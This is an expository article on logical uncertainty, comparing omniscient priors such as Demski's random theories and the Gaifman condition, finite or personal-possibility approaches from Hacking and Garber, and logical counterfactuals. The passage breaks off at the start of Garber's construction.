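# Approaches to logical uncertainty: assuming omniscience, finite fragments and logical counterfactuals compared

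## Why ordinary probability cannot be unsure of a theorem

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Anyone who knows how to compute pi knows enough to work out its millionth digit, but hardly anyone knows what that digit is. Mathematicians accept the usual axioms for the whole numbers without knowing whether those axioms settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. More calculation would remove the doubt about the digit and might remove the doubt about the conjecture.

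Probability theory is the standard tool for handling uncertainty, but its ordinary form gives every theorem probability 1, however hard the theorem is to prove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the attempt to combine logic with probability back through George Boole to Bernoulli. Some of the recent interest comes from artificial intelligence. In the abstract printed in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, that no satisfactory theory of it existed, and that builders of highly reliable artificial reasoners would need one.

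### Sentences, axioms and proofs

In logic, a sentence is a statement in a formal language that is either true or false of the objects it describes. "1 + 1 = 2" is a sentence about numbers, and so are Goldbach's conjecture and the claim that a certain program outputs 0 on a certain input, once they are written in symbols. Axioms are the sentences one starts from. The standard axioms for the natural numbers, called Peano arithmetic (PA), consist of the rules for addition and multiplication and the principle of induction, by which any property that holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, holds of every natural number.

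A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Garrabrant and colleagues use only one rule, modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". A computer can check a proof line by line. It can also generate every possible proof in turn, so every theorem eventually appears.

If PA is consistent, every sentence is exactly one of provable, refutable (PA proves its negation) or independent (PA proves neither the sentence nor its negation). The claim that the millionth digit of pi is a 7 cannot be independent, because a finite calculation settles it and PA can reproduce that calculation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that independent sentences exist, and the best-known example is the sentence that expresses PA's consistency. A search through all proofs eventually stops if the sentence is provable or refutable. If the sentence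 is independent, the search runs forever, and no amount of searching shows that it will never stop.

### A known machine with an unknown output

Garrabrant and colleagues separate logical from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer can know exactly which algorithm the computer runs and still not know what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical. The observer can resolve it by looking at the coin but not by thinking, and can use Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) to take the result into account. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, the uncertainty is logical. The observer has nothing left to observe and is unsure only because they have not done the calculation.

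Most real cases mix empirical and logical uncertainty. A poker player cannot see the other player's cards, and also has no time to work out how often each possible hand would win. The two kinds of uncertainty need different treatment, because an hour of thought about an unseen coin should leave its probability at one half, whereas an hour of computing may well move the probability of a claim about pi to 0 or 1. A theory of logical uncertainty therefore has to describe beliefs that change for good reasons without new evidence from outside.

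### How coherence brings omniscience

The trouble starts from a few innocent-looking conditions. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, an exposition for mathematicians, uses three. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent if

- a trivially true sentence has probability 1;
- equivalent sentences have the same probability;
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), for any sentences A and B.

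For a reasoner who is certain of PA, "equivalent" means that PA proves each sentence from the other.

Suppose that A implies B. Then "B and A" is equivalent to A, since B adds nothing that A did not already bring with it. Splitting B into the cases where A holds and where it fails gives

P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

Probabilities are never negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). A sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it.

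Now let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that B is true. PA proves B, so it also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then B", because an implication with a provable conclusion is itself provable. Hence P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(B), and since P(1 + 1 = 2) is 1, a coherent reasoner must also give B probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation of B, and P(B) is 0. The argument does not depend on the length of the proof, so even a theorem whose shortest proof is extremely long gets probability 1. Philosophers call this certainty of every logical consequence of one's beliefs logical omniscience.

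The culprit is the condition on equivalent sentences. It applies whether or not the reasoner has noticed the equivalence.

Yuan explains what a coherent reasoner can be unsure about using a theorem that he believes to be Haim Gaifman's. A model of PA is a structure in which all the axioms hold, and there are many besides the ordinary numbers. An assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 is coherent exactly when it comes from a probability distribution over these models, with P(A) the total probability of the models in which A is true. A provable sentence is true in every model, so its probability is 1. Only independent sentences are true in some models and false in others, so only they can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The reasoner can still learn that PA is consistent, by discarding the models in which PA is inconsistent, but it can never learn a digit of pi because it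 knew them all from the start.

Theories that treat belief as all-or-nothing, without numerical probabilities, have the same problem when they assume, as they often do, that a believer accepts every logically valid formula. *Understanding conceivability* gives an example in which Peano's postulates are supposed to entail Goldbach's conjecture. We know the postulates, but we still do not know whether the conjecture is true.

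### Good's digit and Savage's bet

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the British statistician I. J. Good treats probability as the logic of degrees of belief. His fourth axiom gives logically equivalent propositions the same probability, so anything implied by logic and pure mathematics has probability 1. He considers the proposition that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. Nobody had done the calculation, and he finds it natural, at least for betting, to put the probability at about 1/10. He concedes that his theory, like most others, "forces us to reject this judgment".

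Good thought this problem also mattered in practice, because chess players and applied mathematicians save time by treating a proposition as true when it is very likely. He gives the example of assuming that a term of a convergent sequence is near the limit because it is close to the two terms before it. He suggested limiting the fourth axiom to equivalences that "you have seen", an idea that later writers took much further.

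In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, raised the related worry that someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Ian Hacking, who quotes the passage, replied that the problem is "entirely general" and concerns logical consequence as such.

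Good objected that the theory rules out a sensible probability, while Savage objected that following the theory is wasteful. An account that allowed a probability of 1/10 would satisfy Good but could still leave Savage's bettor without guidance on when to stop calculating.

### Why "one half" is not enough

In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski use a bet to show why the reasoner cannot call the chance of an odd digit one half and otherwise carry on as before.

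The bet is on whether the googolth digit of pi (the one in place 10^100) is odd. The bettor gives odd and even a probability of one half each. One of these two claims, Q, is false, so it contradicts the axioms. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence (the principle of explosion), so Q implies that the bettor will win a billion dollars. Since Q has probability one half, the bet is worth at least half a billion dollars, and the bettor should be willing to pay that much for it.

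The conclusion is absurd, and by the same rule Q also implies that the bettor will lose a billion dollars. The argument works even though the bettor cannot tell which parity Q is, because the bettor knows that one of the two is false, and the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) holds for every implication, including those that nobody has found. Assigning probability one half to a single false claim about a digit therefore makes the whole assignment unusable, since every sentence that Q implies must then have probability at least one half, including "I win a billion dollars", "I do not win a billion dollars", and "1 + 1 = 3". To avoid this, one must either limit the implications that bind the reasoner or find another account of what would be the case if Q held.

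Dropping the rules of probability altogether is no better. A reasoner who assigns one half to every open question will assign one half to each of the ten possible values of an unknown digit, and these probabilities add up to five instead of one. Someone who doesn't yet know the digit can still know that it cannot be both a 7 and an 8, and their probabilities should reflect that.

Mathematicians also give much more specific estimates than "one half". Yuan notes that, before any trial divisions, a reasonable probability for a large number N to be prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Mathematicians also revise their estimates on evidence that falls well short of proof. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. In the discussion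 below Yuan's post, David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. Experts had reached no consensus on it until William Thurston subsumed it under a broader conjecture and gave evidence for that one. They then came to believe both, although Thurston's work had no direct bearing on Poincaré's claim. The episode shows experts revising their confidence together for reasons they could state, though it does not show what the right probability was at any stage. A theory that gives every theorem probability 1 from the outset cannot represent such revisions.

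### Garrabrant's three approaches

Ordinary probability depends on imagining how things might have gone. Bloom and Demski give the example of a coin that came up heads. We say that tails had a probability of one half and picture the coin landing that way, even though the air currents and the movement of the hand had already determined the result. It is much harder to picture a world in which a digit of pi is different.

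*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) sorts the common responses to the problem into three approaches. The first is to change the question by assuming logical omniscience and assigning probabilities only to independent sentences, in the hope that this will give some insight into the original problem. The second is to consider only a finite set of sentences or deductive rules and assume omniscience about those. The third is to develop a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would describe what would hold if a logical or mathematical fact were different. With such a theory, one could assign probabilities to worlds that are in fact inconsistent.

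Garrabrant remarked that all three approaches keep some form of omniscience. There is a good reason to keep it, since one can prove theorems about a reasoner that obeys exact logical laws somewhere. He proposed instead to judge a reasoner by its long-run behaviour over whole sequences of sentences, and this work led to the market-like algorithms of logical induction.

The boundaries between the approaches are somewhat blurred. Good's amended axiom is closest to the finite approach, because a person has seen only finitely many equivalences at any moment, but Good did not fix that set in advance.

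### Four test questions

The approaches differ most visibly in what they offer on four particular questions.

Full coherence permits only a probability of 0 or 1 for the sentence "this digit of pi is a 7", because the sentence is either provable or refutable. If the digit has not been computed, the common-sense probability is 1/10. That number also needs a justification, since a particular digit is not a random event and nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi in the long run.

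**How probable is Goldbach's conjecture after many successful checks?** The conjecture is a Pi-1 sentence, one of the form "for every number n, a checkable property holds". If such a sentence is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can verify it. If the sentence is true, PA may prove it or may leave it independent. The Gaifman condition is a demand about how the instances bear on the whole. Write ψ(n) for the claim about the number n. The condition then requires that

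P(for every n, ψ(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

Garrabrant and colleagues informally state the condition that belief in a generalisation should approach certainty as the examples seen approach all the examples. They add that no computable method can satisfy both this condition and coherence in the limit. The condition also doesn't determine how confident a mathematician should be in practice, because she can only have checked finitely many cases, and a limit doesn't fix the probability after any finite number of them, even a billion.

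The sentence "PA is consistent" is independent of PA. Most mathematicians are confident that it is true, but no amount of computing from the axioms of PA will prove it. Doubt about it is therefore not logical uncertainty in the strict sense for a reasoner who starts from PA alone. An approach that assigns a probability to every sentence must still assign one to this sentence and explain what it measures.

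Ordinary conditional probability cannot be used to work out what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem's negation has probability 0 and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have proved it, so the question is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible. By explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies everything, anything would follow. A number theorist would answer more usefully that some elliptic curves (curves given by a certain type of cubic equation) would not be modular, meaning that they would lack a link to a family of highly symmetric functions. Garrabrant and colleagues count this as the reasonable reply.

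## Assuming logical omniscience: probabilities only for independent sentences

Garrabrant's first approach leaves the laws of probability alone and asks only what a reasoner should believe about the sentences that PA leaves open.

### Weights on completions

A completion of PA is a consistent set of sentences that includes the axioms and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. One completion consists of all the sentences true of the natural numbers. If PA is consistent, some other completions contain the sentence "PA is inconsistent", because Gödel showed that PA cannot refute it. The sentences true in any model of PA form a completion, and every completion is the set of sentences true in some model.

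A probability distribution over models therefore gives a set of weights on completions. A coherent assignment also determines these weights directly. All sentences can be listed as A1, A2, A3 and so on, and arranged in a tree whose branches fork on each sentence in turn. The first fork divides a total weight of 1 into P(A1) and P(not A1). On the A1 branch, the next fork divides P(A1) into P(A1 and A2) and P(A1 and not A2), which add up to P(A1) by coherence. A branch that contradicts the axioms gets weight 0, so all the weight is on branches that stay consistent forever, and the sentences along each of those form one completion. P(A) is then the total weight of the completions that contain A.

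A coherent assignment gives every theorem probability 1, because no complete, consistent extension of the theory contains the theorem's negation. An independent sentence is true in some of these extensions and false in others, so coherence allows it any probability from 0 to 1.

The mathematical study of such assignments began with Łoś's *On the axiomatic treatment of probability* (1955) and Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964). The idea that probability attaches to the sentences of a theory is older. In *Semantic representation of the probability of formulas in formalized theories* (1975), Łoś names Keynes, Jeffreys, Reichenbach and Carnap among those who held it. This idea is compatible with the textbook theory, in which probability attaches to sets of outcomes, because each sentence corresponds to the set of models in which it is true, as Gaifman and Snir pointed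 out in 1982.

Standard probability theory also requires probabilities to add up over infinitely many exclusive alternatives, whereas coherence requires this only for two at a time. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) show in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that the stronger property follows from coherence. Suppose each sentence in an infinite sequence implies the one before, and no model makes them all true. By the compactness theorem, one of the sentences is contradictory, so the probabilities reach 0 after finitely many steps and no probability is lost in the limit.

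### Demski's random theories

Coherence says which assignments are allowed but does not choose among them. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, offers a recipe for choosing:

1. Draw a sentence at random from a grammar that builds sentences symbol by symbol, so that shorter sentences are likelier.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
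3. Repeat for ever.

The probability of A is the chance that A ends up among the kept sentences. To build in PA, one starts with its axioms among the kept sentences.

The result is coherent. A theorem never contradicts the kept sentences, and every draw has some chance of producing it, so over infinitely many draws the process keeps it with probability 1. The process never keeps a refutable sentence. Once it has kept A, it rejects anything that contradicts a consequence of A, so it eventually keeps every consequence of A too. At least one of any sentence and its negation is always consistent with what the process has kept, so it eventually keeps one of them, and each run produces a completion.

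A toy case with two unanalysed claims, p and q, and the single axiom "p or q" shows where the probabilities come from. Each draw is equally likely to give p, not p, q or not q.

| First draw | What follows | Chance that p ends up true |
|---|---|---|
| p | p is settled | 1 |
| not p | the axiom rules out "not q", so q must follow | 0 |
| q | p and not p are equally likely to come first | 1/2 |
| not q | the axiom rules out "not p", so p must follow | 1 |

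Each row has a chance of 1/4, so P(p) = (1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/4 = 5/8.

Three worlds satisfy the axiom, and p is true in two of them, so weighting the worlds equally would give P(p) = 2/3 instead. Demski's process gives a weight of 3/8 to each world in which exactly one claim is true and only 1/4 to the world in which both are. This is because drawing a negation first determines a world in which only one claim is true, whereas no single sentence on the list determines the world in which both are. Suppose we add the sentence "p and q" to the list and make all five draws equally likely. Drawing the new sentence first makes p true, and after a first draw of q, two of the three sentences that could decide p favour it. P(p) rises to (1 + 0 + 2/3 + 1 + 1)/5 = 11/15, although the meaning of p and the axiom have not changed. Demski's probabilities therefore depend partly on the grammar, which determines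 the stock of sentences.

Some such dependence is hard to avoid, because PA has infinitely many completions and there is no obvious way to weight them equally. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes another rule for choosing the weights, which selects the assignment with the best accuracy score when an adversary picks the true model, but its author ranks this proposal below Demski's.

Every version of Demski's recipe gives each consistent sentence a probability above zero, because any consistent sentence might be drawn first. This matters for learning, since Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero. An earlier construction by Laskey, in work on first-order Bayesian logic, has the same property.

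### Two treatments of "for every number"

Hutter and colleagues start from the more general problem of how to assign probabilities to other sentences when the probabilities of some sentences are known. They want a method that fits the given probabilities, permits consistent inference, and reduces to ordinary deduction when all the probabilities are 0 or 1. It should also allow Bayesian learning from evidence and learning the truth in the limit, and in particular allow examples to confirm a general law.

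The last wish requires some mathematics. Let L be the law "for every n, ψ(n)". Since L implies all its instances, the probability of L after n + 1 favourable instances is

P(L | ψ(0) and … and ψ(n)) = P(L) / P(ψ(0) and … and ψ(n)).

The probability of a law L given its first n instances is P(L) divided by the probability that all n instances hold. The denominator never grows as n increases. The ratio tends to 1 exactly when P(L) is above zero and the denominator tends to P(L). The second requirement is the Gaifman condition. If P(L) were 0.2 and the denominator tended to 0.25, confidence in the law would never rise above 0.8, however many instances were confirmed.

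Hutter and colleagues therefore impose the Gaifman condition and a second requirement, which they name after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero will not happen. In its strong form, Cournot's principle gives positive probability to every sentence that has a model, as Demski's recipe does. This conflicts with the Gaifman condition, as the sentence "PA is consistent" shows. The sentence means that, for every n, the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction from PA. If PA is consistent, PA can verify each instance with a finite check, so each instance has probability 1, and the Gaifman condition then gives the whole sentence probability 1. But "PA is inconsistent" also has a model, so the strong form gives it positive probability, and the two probabilities add up to more than 1.

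The paper keeps the Gaifman condition and weakens Cournot's principle, requiring positive probability only for sentences that have a separating model. In such a model, any two different functions differ on some argument that the language can name. A model of "PA is inconsistent" must contain an extra number, beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, that serves as the supposed proof of a contradiction. No numeral names that number, so the model is not separating and the sentence may have probability 0.

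Assignments that meet both requirements exist whenever the language has countably many symbols. One construction lists all the sentences that have a separating model, chooses one such model for each, and gives the k-th model weight 1/2^k. Every sentence on the list then has positive probability, because it is true in the model chosen for it. The Gaifman condition also holds, because any general claim that is false in a separating model has a counterexample that the language can name. This construction proves that such an assignment exists but does not provide a way to compute it, since no algorithm can decide which sentences belong on the list.

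The weights in this construction are arbitrary, and Hutter and colleagues do not treat any one prior as correct. They suggest that a reasoner with definite probabilities for some sentences move from the prior to the assignment that fits those probabilities and differs least from the prior in relative entropy, a standard measure of how much information separates two distributions.

The two priors differ sharply on arithmetic. Any assignment that gives the axioms of PA probability 1 and satisfies the Gaifman condition gives the right value, 0 or 1, to every claim that a finite calculation can settle. If each ψ(n) is such a claim, the assignment must give "for every n, ψ(n)" probability 1 if all the instances are true and 0 if any is false. Repeating this step for each further "for every" or "there is" extends the result to every sentence in the language of PA, so the Gaifman condition requires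 omniscience about arithmetical truth, not just about proofs.

| Sentence | Demski's recipe, started from PA | Any assignment certain of PA that meets the Gaifman condition |
|---|---|---|
| A true claim about a digit of pi | 1 | 1 |
| Goldbach's conjecture, if PA proves it | 1 | 1 |
| Goldbach's conjecture, if true but independent of PA | strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| "PA is consistent" | strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 |

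So the theorem about confirming general laws applies to laws about things the axioms leave open, such as the colour of ravens, one of the paper's examples. It does not describe a mathematician who checks Goldbach's conjecture case by case, because someone certain of PA already gives every correct instance probability 1, and conditioning on an instance changes nothing.

Demski concedes that his prior does not become certain of a generalisation as its instances accumulate. He thinks this fits the semantics of first-order logic, the logic in which PA is usually written, but "seems to be undesirable in other cases". He later opposed the alternative. In a July 2013 reply to Laurent (2013), in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, he reported that participants in a MIRI workshop had judged the Gaifman condition to be probably a bad idea. He had suggested adding something like it to his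 prior, and Will Sawin had shown that this leads to bad results. Demski added that no assignment a program can approximate satisfies the condition in its unrestricted form.

### Having one model in mind

Soares and Fallenstein describe the reasoner as having one particular model of PA in mind without being able to compute which one, and ask what its prior over models should be. This explains what a probability for an independent sentence could mean. Most people who talk about numbers mean the ordinary ones, and every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false of those. But no program can list exactly the true sentences, so a reasoner with time for every proof from PA would still not know whether some sentences are true.

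It also shows how the two priors differ. If the reasoner knows that it means the ordinary numbers, then a completion containing "PA is inconsistent" describes the wrong structure, and Demski's recipe wrongly gives it some probability. The Gaifman condition expresses that knowledge. A defender of Demski can answer that the reasoner has only the axioms to go on, and that they do not exclude the unwanted structures, so the probability correctly reflects what the axioms leave open. This answer is plausible for a machine that knows about numbers only through a list of axioms. It is less convincing for people, who are usually much surer that PA is consistent than Demski's grammar would make them.

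The case for assuming omniscience does not depend on settling that dispute. One argument is that a theory of good weights describes where a limited reasoner should end up, provided that its probabilities converge over time and it comes to respect each logical relation it proves. The values it converges to must be coherent, because each coherence condition is one of those relations. They are therefore weights on completions, even if the reasoner was not designed with completions in mind. Garrabrant and colleagues, who set out to judge reasoners by their long-run behaviour, prove that their own algorithm's probabilities converge to a coherent assignment. Soares regarded conditions on the ideal prior as a litmus test for proposals and expected that the prior and its approximation would have to be developed together.

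The approach also treats axiom systems as hypotheses. In Demski's recipe, a short set of axioms has a fair chance of being selected early, and its consequences are then accepted too. Conditioning on an accepted sentence shifts probability towards theories that include it. In the toy case, learning p lowers the probability of q from 5/8 to 2/5, because p alone satisfies the axiom. A mathematician deciding whether to adopt a new axiom, or a scientist comparing two formal theories of the same data, is plausibly doing something similar.

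Demski's precedent was Ray Solomonoff's universal prior for predicting strings of bits, which takes the probability of a string to be the chance that a universal computer, fed random bits, prints it. Up to a constant factor, this prior gives every string at least as much probability as any computable prior does, so it can learn any computable pattern. Demski argues that numbering the sentences and treating their truth values as such a string would not be enough, because the universal prior does not use the fact that the bits stand for sentences. After learning A, it would still give some probability to "not A". His random theories avoid this problem. He conjectures that when one encodes strings of bits in logic, the resulting prior matches a relative of Solomonoff's in a weak sense: each needs at most a constant multiple of the evidence that the other needs to reach a given conclusion.

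He left that as a conjecture, and later work gives some reason for caution. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a modified prior that Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant devised. Instead of sampling sentences directly, it samples machines that print them. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that, contrary to what one might expect, this prior does not share Solomonoff induction's strengths on empirical problems, although its author calls the argument a proof sketch with a hole at the end.

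### Whether the approach changes the question

As Garrabrant said, assuming logical omniscience and using probabilities only for independent sentences changes the question. This approach still rules out Good's judgment of 1/10 for a digit of pi, and it still requires Savage's bettor to know the digit before betting.

Alex Mennen, who has written on logical induction, makes the complaint more exact by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. He uses "logical uncertainty" for questions that a known procedure would settle if one had the resources to run it, such as whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes. He uses "mathematical uncertainty" when no such procedure is known, as with the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Ordinary probability fits logical uncertainty poorly, he argues, because the reasoner's ignorance is about what coherence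 itself requires. For mathematical uncertainty, one can study the distribution over complete theories that a reasoner would approach in the long run and apply ordinary probability to it, using evidence such as physical experiments or mathematicians' intuitions.

On Mennen's division, the omniscient approach answers a real question, but it doesn't answer the one about the digit or fully answer the one about conjectures. Mathematicians often gain confidence in a conjecture by checking examples, but Mennen points out that this evidence has no effect here, because each example already has probability 0 or 1 in the long-run distribution. Goldbach's conjecture is hard to place in his division, since a search for counterexamples would settle it only if it is false.

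Mennen suspects that only logical uncertainty has practical uses. For example, an eavesdropper with an encrypted message has a procedure for reading it and lacks only the computing power. One reply was that general facts are useful even to someone who cares only about particular calculations. The theorem that n objects have n! orderings lets a program compute 100! instead of counting the orderings one at a time. Mennen answered that counting would settle the claim for any particular n, so uncertainty about it still counts as logical. This answer defends his definition but doesn't refute the reply, because a reasoner that ignores general theorems will often be slower at particular calculations.

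Defenders of the omniscient approach can also point to computable approximations of it. Demski gives a program that approximates his prior. To estimate the probability of A, it builds a random theory by drawing sentences, and after each draw it searches for a contradiction for a set time. If it finds one, it drops the latest sentence. Once A or "not A" has joined the theory, the program records which one and starts again with a longer search time. Every contradiction has a proof of some finite length, so theories with undetected contradictions become rare, and the share of runs that end with A approaches P(A). In an earlier online thread, *Prior over assertions*, Demski (2009) had already noted that a program can approximate a prior of this kind, as it can Solomonoff's, though not necessarily efficiently.

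At any finite stage this program is uncertain about theorems. Demski observes that if the proof of A is too long to find in the time allowed, the program treats A exactly like a sentence that has no proof. He expects the probability of an unproved generalisation to tend to rise as its instances are confirmed, though he says this cannot be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

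So the approach does produce intermediate probabilities for digits of pi, but the theory of the ideal prior gives no way to judge whether they are any good. Every coherent assignment that is certain of PA agrees about the digits, so nothing in the limit favours one sequence of estimates over another. If we altered Demski's program to give 99% to every claim about an uncomputed digit, true or false, and to correct itself only when the calculation was finished, it would still converge to the same prior.

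Before the unaltered program can compute the millionth digit of pi, it may have time to find only the easy contradictions, which is enough to establish that exactly one of the ten claims of the form "the millionth digit of pi is a 7" is true. If the grammar is equally likely to produce each of the ten claims, and equally likely to produce each of their negations, then by symmetry each digit gets a probability of 1/10, which is Good's number. With less time, the program might not find that the claims exclude one another, and the answer would be nearer one half. The symmetry also fails in a notation that writes 7 as "the successor of the successor of …" and so on down to 0, because claims about small digits are shorter. The program therefore gets 1/10 only when the notation treats the ten digits alike, and it makes no use of the digits it has already computed.

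A result from MIRI's December 2013 workshop shows that the problem is more than notational. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn (2013) reports an example due to Paul Christiano. It uses 10^100 logically unrelated claims, φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and a measure of length that makes each claim as likely to come up as its negation, so each has probability 1/2. After conditioning on the statement that exactly 90% of the claims are true, the probability of any particular claim should be 0.9 without further information.

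Demski's process in effect flips a fair coin for each claim as it comes up. After about 2 × 10^99 claims, half of them false, it has reached the permitted 10% of falsehoods, so all the rest must be true. This gives the required average of 0.9 over all the claims. But claims with short names tend to come up early, while the coin is still fair, so their probabilities stay near 0.5. The same holds for a claim about an enormous number with a short description. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* gives the example of multiplying pi by a tower of four sevens, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by 10^100. Conditional on a strong statistical trend, the process therefore assigns high probability to the trend failing disproportionately often in the cases that are easiest to write down.

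Since the claims φ(n) are independent of the axioms, the fault is in the ideal prior as well as its early stages. It also damages the defence based on those stages, because estimating an unknown digit from the frequency of 7s among known digits uses this kind of trend. The workshop's most promising repair was to condition instead on the statement that a claim drawn at random, using the prior's own weighting towards short sentences, is true with probability 90%. The language would then have to be able to describe the prior's own weights, and Hahn presents the idea as unfinished.

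Later work aimed directly at improving the intermediate estimates. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) built an algorithm around a test of such estimates. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes two goals for a reasoner. Its probabilities should track the logical relations among claims, and it should assign roughly 10% probability to an unknown digit of pi being a 7 after observing, without proof, that the digits tend to be evenly spread. At that point, MIRI's researchers could achieve either goal but found it difficult to achieve both at once.

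## Requiring coherence only with what has been proved

In 1950 Good suggested that the axiom about equivalent sentences should cover only the equivalences a person has seen. Philosophers who took up this idea weakened the demand for coherence so that someone could reasonably be uncertain about the digit of pi. Their proposals belong with Garrabrant's second, finite approach, but these philosophers had scientists and bettors in mind rather than programs.

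### Hacking's personal possibilities

One can state the usual axioms in terms of logical possibility. For any sentences A and B,

- P(A) ≥ 0;
- P(A) = 1 if "not A" is logically impossible;
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if "A and B" is logically impossible.

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) replaces logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. A sentence therefore has to have probability 1 only if the person knows it is true, and the probability that at least one of two sentences is true has to equal the sum of their probabilities only if the person knows that the sentences exclude each other. These conditions come from the philosopher Ellery Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), and Hacking's own axioms took a different form.

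The proposal needs a narrow sense of "know". Hacking adopts what he calls the examiner's view, on which someone can know p, know "if p then q", know that modus ponens is valid, and still not know q because they have never put these together. Otherwise anyone who knew the axioms of PA would count as knowing every theorem. He also attaches probabilities to sentences rather than propositions, because philosophers often treat logically equivalent sentences as expressing one proposition, and nobody can know and doubt the same proposition.

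On this view, a proof rules out possibilities just as an observation does. Seeing that a coin landed heads rules out tails, and finishing a calculation rules out nine of the ten possible digits. The rule that P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B now applies only to implications that the person knows. This solves the problem for Bloom and Demski's bettor, who gave probability one half to a false claim about a digit and so had to give at least that probability to receiving a billion dollars. The bettor knows that the digit is either odd or even, but not both, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. But the bettor doesn't know which claim is false, and so doesn't know that either one implies anything about a billion dollars.

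Hacking's axioms therefore permit Good's probability of 1/10 for each possible digit. They also permit 0.91 for 7 and 0.01 for each of the others, because these probabilities add up to 1 too.

Checking cases of Goldbach's conjecture can now change its probability, as it could not for an omniscient reasoner. Suppose a mathematician gives the conjecture probability 0.5 and the next unchecked case 0.99. She knows that the conjecture implies the case, so verifying the case raises the conjecture's probability to 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. The size of the increase depends entirely on her two initial probabilities. She can also condition on the negation of Fermat's Last Theorem, to ask what would probably follow if the theorem were false, until she learns of a proof.

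### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Hacking was mainly concerned with what a person may believe at one time. In the 1980s a puzzle about scientific evidence led philosophers to ask how beliefs should change when someone discovers a logical fact.

In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The perihelion, the point of the orbit nearest the Sun, moves round slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century. Write T for Einstein's theory and E for the fact about Mercury. On the usual Bayesian account, E supports T if P(T | E) is greater than P(T). But Einstein was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1 and P(T and E) = P(T). Hence

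P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T).

The philosopher Clark Glymour concluded in 1980 that, on Bayesian principles, evidence already known can never support a new theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* explains that such evidence has probability 1, so it fits the theory and its negation equally well and cannot favour either.

Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), traces the puzzle to logical omniscience. In Garber's view, Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that T entails E. An omniscient scientist could not make that discovery, having seen everything the theory entails on first considering it. If Garber is right, omniscience also distorts accounts of learning from experience, where philosophers had accepted it as a harmless idealisation.

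He excludes cases where someone builds a theory specifically to explain E and knows from the start that it does. The theory's initial probability already reflects that success, so the success should not count again.

Mercury's orbit no longer raises any physicist's confidence in Einstein's theory, yet physicists still call it good evidence. Garber suggests asking how much it would raise their confidence if they had not already known about it. Eells objects that there may be no fact about what someone without that knowledge would have believed, and that the person might even be dead, if knowing the evidence once saved their life. He prefers to say that evidence E supports a theory T, for a given person, if learning E raised that person's confidence in T at some time in the past. If discovering an entailment raised their confidence, that discovery remains part of the evidence.

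### Garber's extra sentences

Garber first considers what Good called evolving or dynamic probability. On this account, someone who learns that T entails E sets P(E | T) to 1 and adjusts everything else to restore coherence as far as possible. Garber objects that this doesn't determine the new probabilities. If P(T) was 0.2 and P(T and E) was 0.15, the two must now be equal, but the scientist can lower P(T) to 0.15, raise P(T and E) to 0.2, or raise both to 0.3. The account also fails in the Mercury case, because E is already certain, so P(E | T) is already 1 and the discovery changes nothing.

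Garber wants scientists to learn logical facts as they learn other facts, by conditioning on them. This requires "T entails E" to have a probability below 1 beforehand, even if it is true. To allow this, he gives up on a single language in which a "scientific robot" could express all of science. He instead compares the Bayesian method to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences relevant to the problem.

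The construction takes three steps:

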